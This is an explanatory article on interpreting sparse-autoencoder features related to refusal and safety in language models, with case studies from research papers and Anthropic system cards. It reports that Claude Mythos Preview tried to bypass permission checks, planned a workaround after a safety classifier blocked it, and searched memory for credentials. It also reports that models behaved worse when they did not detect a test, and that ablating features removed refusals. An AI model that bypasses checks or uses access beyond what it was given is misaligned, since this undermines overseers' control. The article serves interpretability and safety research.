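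*Feature Guided SAE Steering for Refusal Rate Control* also reports favourable results for a Llama model, Llama 3 8B. Its researchers chose which features to change by comparing contrasting prompts, and they report that safety improved by 18.9% and usefulness by 11.1%. They conclude that careful feature selection can overcome the usual trade-off between the two. These percentages depend on the benchmarks used, so they don't directly show how Phi-3 Mini would have performed with a better-chosen feature. But together with the results of Deng and colleagues, they suggest that changing a refusal-related feature doesn't always cause losses like those in Phi-3 Mini.

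### Predicting side effects before changing a feature

Measuring side effects takes a lot of compute because each candidate feature needs its own runs on every benchmark. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties of the feature that take little compute to calculate. These included how often the feature is active, which other features are active with it, how similar its direction is to those of its neighbours, and how much its direction changes the output scores if the remaining layers are skipped.

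Duan amplified 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties to use as prediction targets, both on text from Wikipedia. Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in output scores on each text and the average change over all texts. A value of 1 means the amplification always pushes the output along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of later-layer features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

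In all four models, the easily computed properties predicted these measurements better than the feature's frequency or typical strength did. Duan then used the predictions to pick features from a held-out set and compared, on new text, those expected to be "clean" with those expected to be "messy".

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
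| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The predictions helped in every model, but only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its reduction in collateral spread was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Of the larger models, Llama had the best result, with about a quarter less collateral spread for the features expected to be clean. The gain in Gemma was only 4%. Stability was also low in both larger models, even for the selected features, so amplifying the same feature changed the output quite differently from one text to the next.

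The most useful predictor also varied, from how crowded the directions around a feature are in GPT-2 to the feature's direct effect on output scores in Llama. A researcher who moves to another model therefore has to amplify a sample of its features and fit the predictions again, which limits how much work the predictions save.

None of these measurements involved refusal or benchmark scores. A feature with little collateral spread on Wikipedia text might still cause many unnecessary refusals in conversation. For now, such predictions are most useful for deciding which features to test first.

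### Safety criticality and silent features

Ablation gives a direct measure of how much refusal depends on one feature. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, call it safety criticality. They take harmful prompts that the model refuses and on which the feature is active, ablate the feature, and calculate

$$\text{safety criticality} = \frac{\text{refused prompts that the model now answers}}{\text{refused prompts tested}}.$$

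If changing a feature makes 8 of 20 refusals disappear, its criticality is 0.4. Swain and Dutta used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They measured 50 candidate features in each of five small models, two of which had no chat tuning. The highest criticality for a single feature was between about 0.5 and 0.85, depending on the model.

They call a feature "causally validated" if its criticality is above zero, and 78% to 100% of the candidates met this standard. The standard is low, because if a judge misread 5% of replies as answers, a feature with no effect would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success in 20 prompts. Such errors can't explain all the results, though, since all 47 validated features in Gemma 2 2B had a criticality of at least 0.2. A feature's criticality, given with the number of prompts tested, is much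 more informative than the label "validated".

A feature with low criticality may still be closely related to refusal. Among ten features that Swain and Dutta interpreted in Gemma 2 2B, the one covering the widest range of harms had the lowest criticality, 0.49, while two narrower ones had values above 0.8. They attribute this to several other features covering the same harms as the broad one, so removing it affects the model less.

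Swain and Dutta focus mainly on features that are inactive on a prompt, which make up about 99% of the dictionary. A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt contributes to its input or because other features suppress it. For example, suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 3. On a cake recipe, nothing contributes to that input, so it stays at 0. On a harmful request presented as fiction, the request might contribute 5 while features for storytelling subtract 4, leaving 1. A dashboard shows zero activation in both cases, but in the second, the feature would have been active without the storytelling features, and the model might then have refused.

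Swain and Dutta call a feature of the second kind suppressed. To find such features, they multiply three quantities: how strongly refused prompts drive the feature, how strongly other active features inhibit it, and its safety criticality. They intend the score to be high only when all three are high. But the first two are measured relative to the average feature, so both can be negative, which makes their product positive. A feature two standard deviations below average on both would score the same as one two standard deviations above average on both, if their criticality were equal. The three quantities therefore need to be checked separately.

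The evidence for suppression comes from pairs of prompts that present the same harmful request differently, where the model refused one and answered the other. In three chat models, the highest-scoring features were up to 80% less active on the version the model answered, and the influence suppressing them was usually two to four times as strong. Swain and Dutta also strengthened that influence without changing the prompt. At the highest setting, the model stopped refusing 29% of the prompts, compared with 5% when they changed random active features from the same layers.

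This makes a zero on a dashboard harder to interpret. Safety criticality is measured only on prompts where a feature is active, so it can't directly show how the feature's inactivity affected the model's response to another prompt. It does show that the feature can matter. If such a feature is inactive on a harmful request that the model answered, researchers have good reason to look for what might be suppressing it.

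The most critical feature is not necessarily the one that stops activating when the model answers. In the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, the feature with the highest criticality (0.825) was 16% more active on the prompt versions that the model answered, so someone watching only that feature would have expected a refusal.

Swain and Dutta also found that restoring a suppressed feature to its earlier strength rarely brought the refusal back. They infer that refusal depends on several features together, so a single feature can be necessary for some refusals but not sufficient. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a behaviour can return even while the targeted features stay suppressed, mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce.

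## Reading and reporting a dashboard for one conversation

People usually open a live display to see which features were active in a single conversation where a model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. One conversation is too little evidence to test a label or measure a feature's effect, so the reader has to rely on earlier tests of the same features.

### Where the numbers came from

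A report of a feature's strength should first explain how somebody obtained it. Other people can check the figure only if the report gives:

- the exact model and version
- the layer, and whether the SAE reads the residual stream or the MLP output
- the SAE and the feature's index number
- the full text that the model processed, including the chat template and any instructions from the operator
- the tokens on which the software read the feature, and whether the figure is a single value, an average or a maximum
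- the threshold for calling the feature active, and the texts used to set it
- the source of the label, and its score on new text

For an open model, anyone with this record can rerun the same text and should get the same strengths, apart from small rounding differences.

The model version matters even in a developer's own reports. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model and its tests. The SAE used there reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and comes from a snapshot taken during the later stages of training. The researchers analysed several early versions of the model and warn that the behaviour they describe may not fully match that of the final version.

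TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers found hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions. But in the system card, 7.6% is the share of the model's turns in simulated test conversations that showed any awareness of being tested, including turns where the model mentioned it openly. The hidden part of the figure came from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, rather than from SAE features. In transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, the same tool found hidden awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%.

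### When a chatbot reports its own features

If a user asks a chatbot which of its features are active, it may reply with a plausible table of values, such as "harm boundary: 0.87" and "policy guard: 0.74". These figures are generated text unless they come from an instrumented run, in which software records the model's activations and passes them to an SAE. The SAE's output isn't included in the model's input, so the model can't look up a feature's index number or strength.

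Users of a closed model can't do an instrumented run themselves. Some chatbots may be able to call a tool that runs an SAE on an open model. The numbers would be real measurements of the open model, but that may not be the model writing the reply.

Models might still have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model detected an "injected thought". To get a direction for each of 50 words, he recorded the activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before using the word. Requiring the report to come first ruled out cases where the model could have worked out the answer from its own reply.

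Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are good evidence of some access to internal states, though that access was unreliable. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injection.

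Even when a model correctly reports an injected concept, it may invent details. Claude described one such concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey says such descriptions may be embellishments. He also injected random directions, which had to be much stronger before the model reported them. At that higher strength, it reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern.

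*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a much smaller effect when researchers simply asked another model whether they had injected a concept. The probability of "Yes" rose from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. Detecting that difference reliably from the replies alone would take roughly 40,000 per condition.

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and the model notices 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm. When it reports noticing nothing, the probability of an injection is still 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%.

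These experiments tested whether a model could notice one strong, artificial change to its internal state and name it. To list the strengths of ten SAE features to two decimal places, a model would need far more access to that state. Lindsey also points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invention. If a chatbot attributes a refusal to a "policy guard" feature, the user has at most a hypothesis to test by running the model and recording its activations.

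### An English request and its Hindi version

Weng and colleagues used instrumented runs to examine in more detail the request about child sexual exploitation that their model refused in English but answered in Hindi.

For the English request, the first active features in their diagram were for words about trading, family relationships and sex. Features for transactions, sexual exploitation and violence were active in the middle and later layers. The moderation feature described earlier was active at layer 35, the model's last layer. Several of these features were weaker in Hindi.

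| Layer and feature | Label | English | Hindi | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, feature 16378 | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking | 0.62 | 0 | 0% |
| 17, feature 1212 | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking | 0.47 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 17, feature 20271 | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking | 0.42 | 0.34 | 81% |
| 26, feature 3138 | Explicit sexual violence, crime | 0.33 | 0.12 | 38% |
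| 35, feature 12089 | Adult-restricted content requiring moderation | 0.41 | 0.08 | 20% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the model answered in Hindi because it did not understand concepts such as sexual exploitation. The table only partly supports this, because one of the three exploitation features kept 81% of its strength. The Hindi diagram also includes layer-26 features for salaries and for adult content in general that the English one lacks. The model may have represented the request as a different kind of subject.

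Several other explanations fit the same numbers, and each needs its own test.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents this harm poorly in Hindi | Train a linear probe on harmful and harmless Hindi requests | The probe separates them poorly |
| Other features represent the harm in Hindi | Train the same probe, then search the whole dictionary | The probe works well, and other features are active on the harmful requests |
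| The layer-35 feature follows the coming reply, not the content | Compare refused and answered harmful requests within each language | The feature is active mainly before refusals |
| The translation changed the request or spread it over more tokens | Use several independent translations and compare the same key words | The gap between the languages shrinks |
| The match with refusal is a coincidence | Repeat with many requests and several replies to each | The gap no longer goes with the model's answers |

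The third explanation deserves particular attention because layer 35 is very close to the output. Even a reading taken before the reply begins could reflect words the model is about to write.

Coincidence is also hard to rule out with so few cases. Weng and colleagues found similar chains of features in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, where the model gave safe replies. This brings the total to five languages, and the model failed in only one. If a feature's strength varied between languages for reasons unrelated to refusal, it would still have a one-in-five chance of being weakest in the language where the model failed.

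None of these tests would show whether the weak feature contributed to the harmful answer. To test this, researchers could raise the feature to its English strength on Hindi requests and count the refusals, with random features as a control. If the model refused more often than it did with the random features, that would be evidence of an effect. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since Swain and Dutta found that restoring one suppressed feature rarely brought a refusal back.

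### Three features and twenty websites

Weng and colleagues' other case study has better controls. They asked the model 50 times about each of 20 pornographic websites and recorded how often it described the site as an adult site. They also averaged the strengths of the three adult-content features over the first few tokens after the web address.

They then repeated the test with 20 ordinary websites and 20 invented addresses that resembled pornographic ones. Feature 18429 at layer 26 was almost inactive on the ordinary sites and most of the invented ones. It was moderately active on some invented addresses, which the model typically described as pornographic with high confidence. The feature therefore followed the model's classification even when it was wrong. Weng and colleagues found that the other two features, both at layer 17, responded more to patterns in the address.

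To find out why all three features barely activated on OnlyFans, a researcher could train a linear probe on the other sites and apply it to this one. If the probe detected adult content, the information was present but the three features did not respond to it. The researcher could also read the features on every token, because the model might recognise the site later than the first few tokens after the address.

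Weng and colleagues describe their evidence as mostly correlational. In preliminary tests, they amplified a pornography feature and a profanity feature, and the model's replies changed in the direction their labels suggest. At the strongest setting for the pornography feature, the model's MMLU score also fell from 49.8% to 27.9%, close to chance. These tests support the claim that those two features affect the model's replies, but provide little evidence about the layer-35 feature or the three website features.

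### Common reading errors

Strengths of different features aren't on a common scale. A strength of 0.41 is high for a feature whose usual maximum is 0.5 and negligible for one whose maximum is 12. Features' directions can also differ in length. A feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 3 adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction, while one with strength 5 and a direction of length 1 adds a vector of length 5. Comparing 0.41 with 0.08 for the same feature in two languages avoids this problem. When comparing different features, it is better to give each strength as a percentile of that feature's own activations on similar text. Weng and colleagues' display sorts features by normalised strength for this or a similar reason.

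A dashboard that shows only the top few features doesn't show how many others were active. In Weng and colleagues' preferred setting, each SAE has 200 active features per token, so their five layers produce 1,000 non-zero strengths per token and 30,000 for a 30-token request. Their display also covers only safety-related features, and the 1,758 labelled ones are about 1.7% of the 102,400 features in the five dictionaries. Even for a cake recipe, any feature shown would have a safety-related label. A report should therefore state how many features were active and how the ones shown were chosen.

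Readers also often misinterpret zero activations. Apart from absorption and suppression, the dictionary may lack a feature for the concept. In one case Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and the activation verbalizer's output described thoughts about being graded on roughly 10% of tokens. The researchers found no SAE feature for this and suspected that their SAE was too small. That is plausible, but they also warn that verbalizer output can include made-up details, and the task's instructions had mentioned a reward. The safest way to report a zero is to say that the named feature was below the threshold.

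Choosing which token to report after seeing the activations makes almost any feature look relevant. Suppose a dashboard has 100 safety features, each active at random on one token in 1,000. In a conversation of 500 tokens, each feature has a 39% chance of being active at least once, so about 39 would appear somewhere even if none had anything to do with the conversation. The reader should choose a position, such as the last token before the reply, before looking at the activations. If the report uses the maximum activation over a whole conversation, it should compare it with maxima from ordinary conversations of similar length.

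The easiest mistake is to treat a list of labels as an explanation of the model's reply. Weng and colleagues describe the English refusal as the result of a "concept-driven reasoning chain", from words to concepts to refusal. Their diagram shows which features were active at each layer, but not whether those features influenced one another. A researcher could test for a link by suppressing an earlier feature and measuring the change in a later one, as Yeo and colleagues did with harm and refusal features. Readers can also test themselves by hiding the replies and predicting from the labels alone which requests the model refused. If they do no better than chance, their explanation probably depended on knowing the outcome.

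### How system cards report features

Anthropic's system cards from 2025 and 2026 include some of these checks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) examines features connected with the model's recognition that it was being tested, including one labeled "Fake or suspicious content". When researchers suppressed this feature, the model behaved worse in simulated conversations. The strongest effects in this experiment were clearly larger than those from changing random features by the same amount.

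The researchers then checked whether the features predicted behaviour when nobody changed them. They collected ten replies to each of 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Four features together identified replies that mentioned a test only modestly well. Among the remaining replies, the features only weakly predicted whether the model behaved well. A feature can therefore have a clear effect when researchers change it and still explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

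These readings included the reply, so the features might have responded to what the model had already written. The researchers repeated the analysis on the prompts alone, which is a better test of prediction, and found even weaker relationships. However, all ten replies to a prompt share the same prompt activations, so those activations can't explain why the model behaved well in one reply and badly in another.

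One activation can be difficult to interpret. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that a "fraud/deception" feature was active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless training exercises. The researchers suggest that the feature might have been part of a check for deceptive roleplay, which would let the model refuse if necessary. They couldn't rule out that the model treated the roleplay itself as deception. The label may also be too narrow, because many of the feature's top examples involve false identities. A feature for assumed identities would be active on harmless roleplay without any judgement about deception.

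The same card reports random-feature controls for a separate set of experiments on test awareness. In simulated conversations, suppressing random features also increased misbehaviour, though less than suppressing the chosen features did. The researchers infer that part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. Without the control, they would have attributed the whole increase to test awareness.

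In 2026 the use of features became more routine. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, lists them among several practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. By April, the company was using features to monitor training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview on a large scale. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Use pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and add notable features found during other investigations.
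2. Record each feature's maximum activation on every sampled transcript.
3. Flag transcripts whose maximum is in the top 1% relative to a separate calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and remove groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. Filter the remaining groups for concerning behaviour and have people review the worst.

The later steps are essential because high activations are common when there are many features. If 100 independent features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 63% of ordinary transcripts will have at least one flag. The fourth step uses Claude, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, points out that evaluators from the same model family may share the same assumptions. Human review reduces this risk only for transcripts that the automatic filters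 keep.

In one case from the Mythos card, a policy feature is unusually easy to distinguish from an external filter. During a coding task, Claude tried to add a setting that would bypass permission checks, and a separate safety classifier blocked it. A "policy violation" feature was active during the attempt and again when Claude acknowledged the block. Claude then planned a workaround, and another feature related to policy violations became active, along with several for secrecy and evasion. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and Claude wrote a version without the setting.

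The researchers conclude that the "policy violation" features tracked the act of circumventing a check. The features were active while the model was still trying to get round the block, so they did not mean that it was about to refuse. They also did not show that the model considered the workaround wrong, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated it as legitimate.

Changing a feature can produce equally unexpected results. In another transcript, Claude was searching a computer's memory for login credentials, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying this feature reduced the searching, often because the model stopped and refused. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, but the model continued with ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common, while stronger amplification mostly produced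 refusals. An "unsafe code" feature can therefore be active when the model carries out an unsafe action or when it refuses one. A report that claims an effect from changing a feature has to give the strength tested.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A careful report on Weng and colleagues' layer-35 feature could be short: "In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, feature 12089 at layer 35 had a strength of 0.41 on an English request and 0.08 on its Hindi version. The model refused the first and answered the second." We would need more evidence to call the feature a detector of harmful content or a cause of the refusal.

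| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the layer-35 feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Active here" | An instrumented run with a full record, a token position and threshold chosen beforehand, and the feature's usual range on similar text | Recorded strengths of 0.41 and 0.08 |
| "Detects this concept" | Rates of false positives and misses on new texts, including near misses, rewordings and other languages | One match in English and a much weaker response in Hindi |
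| "Predicts refusal" | Activity before the reply on new harmful and harmless requests, both refused and answered, compared with a linear probe and a keyword baseline | One refused request and one answered request |
| "Contributes to refusal" | A change in refusals when researchers amplify or ablate the feature, compared with random features, with checks for damage to general ability | None, since the reported interventions were on other features |
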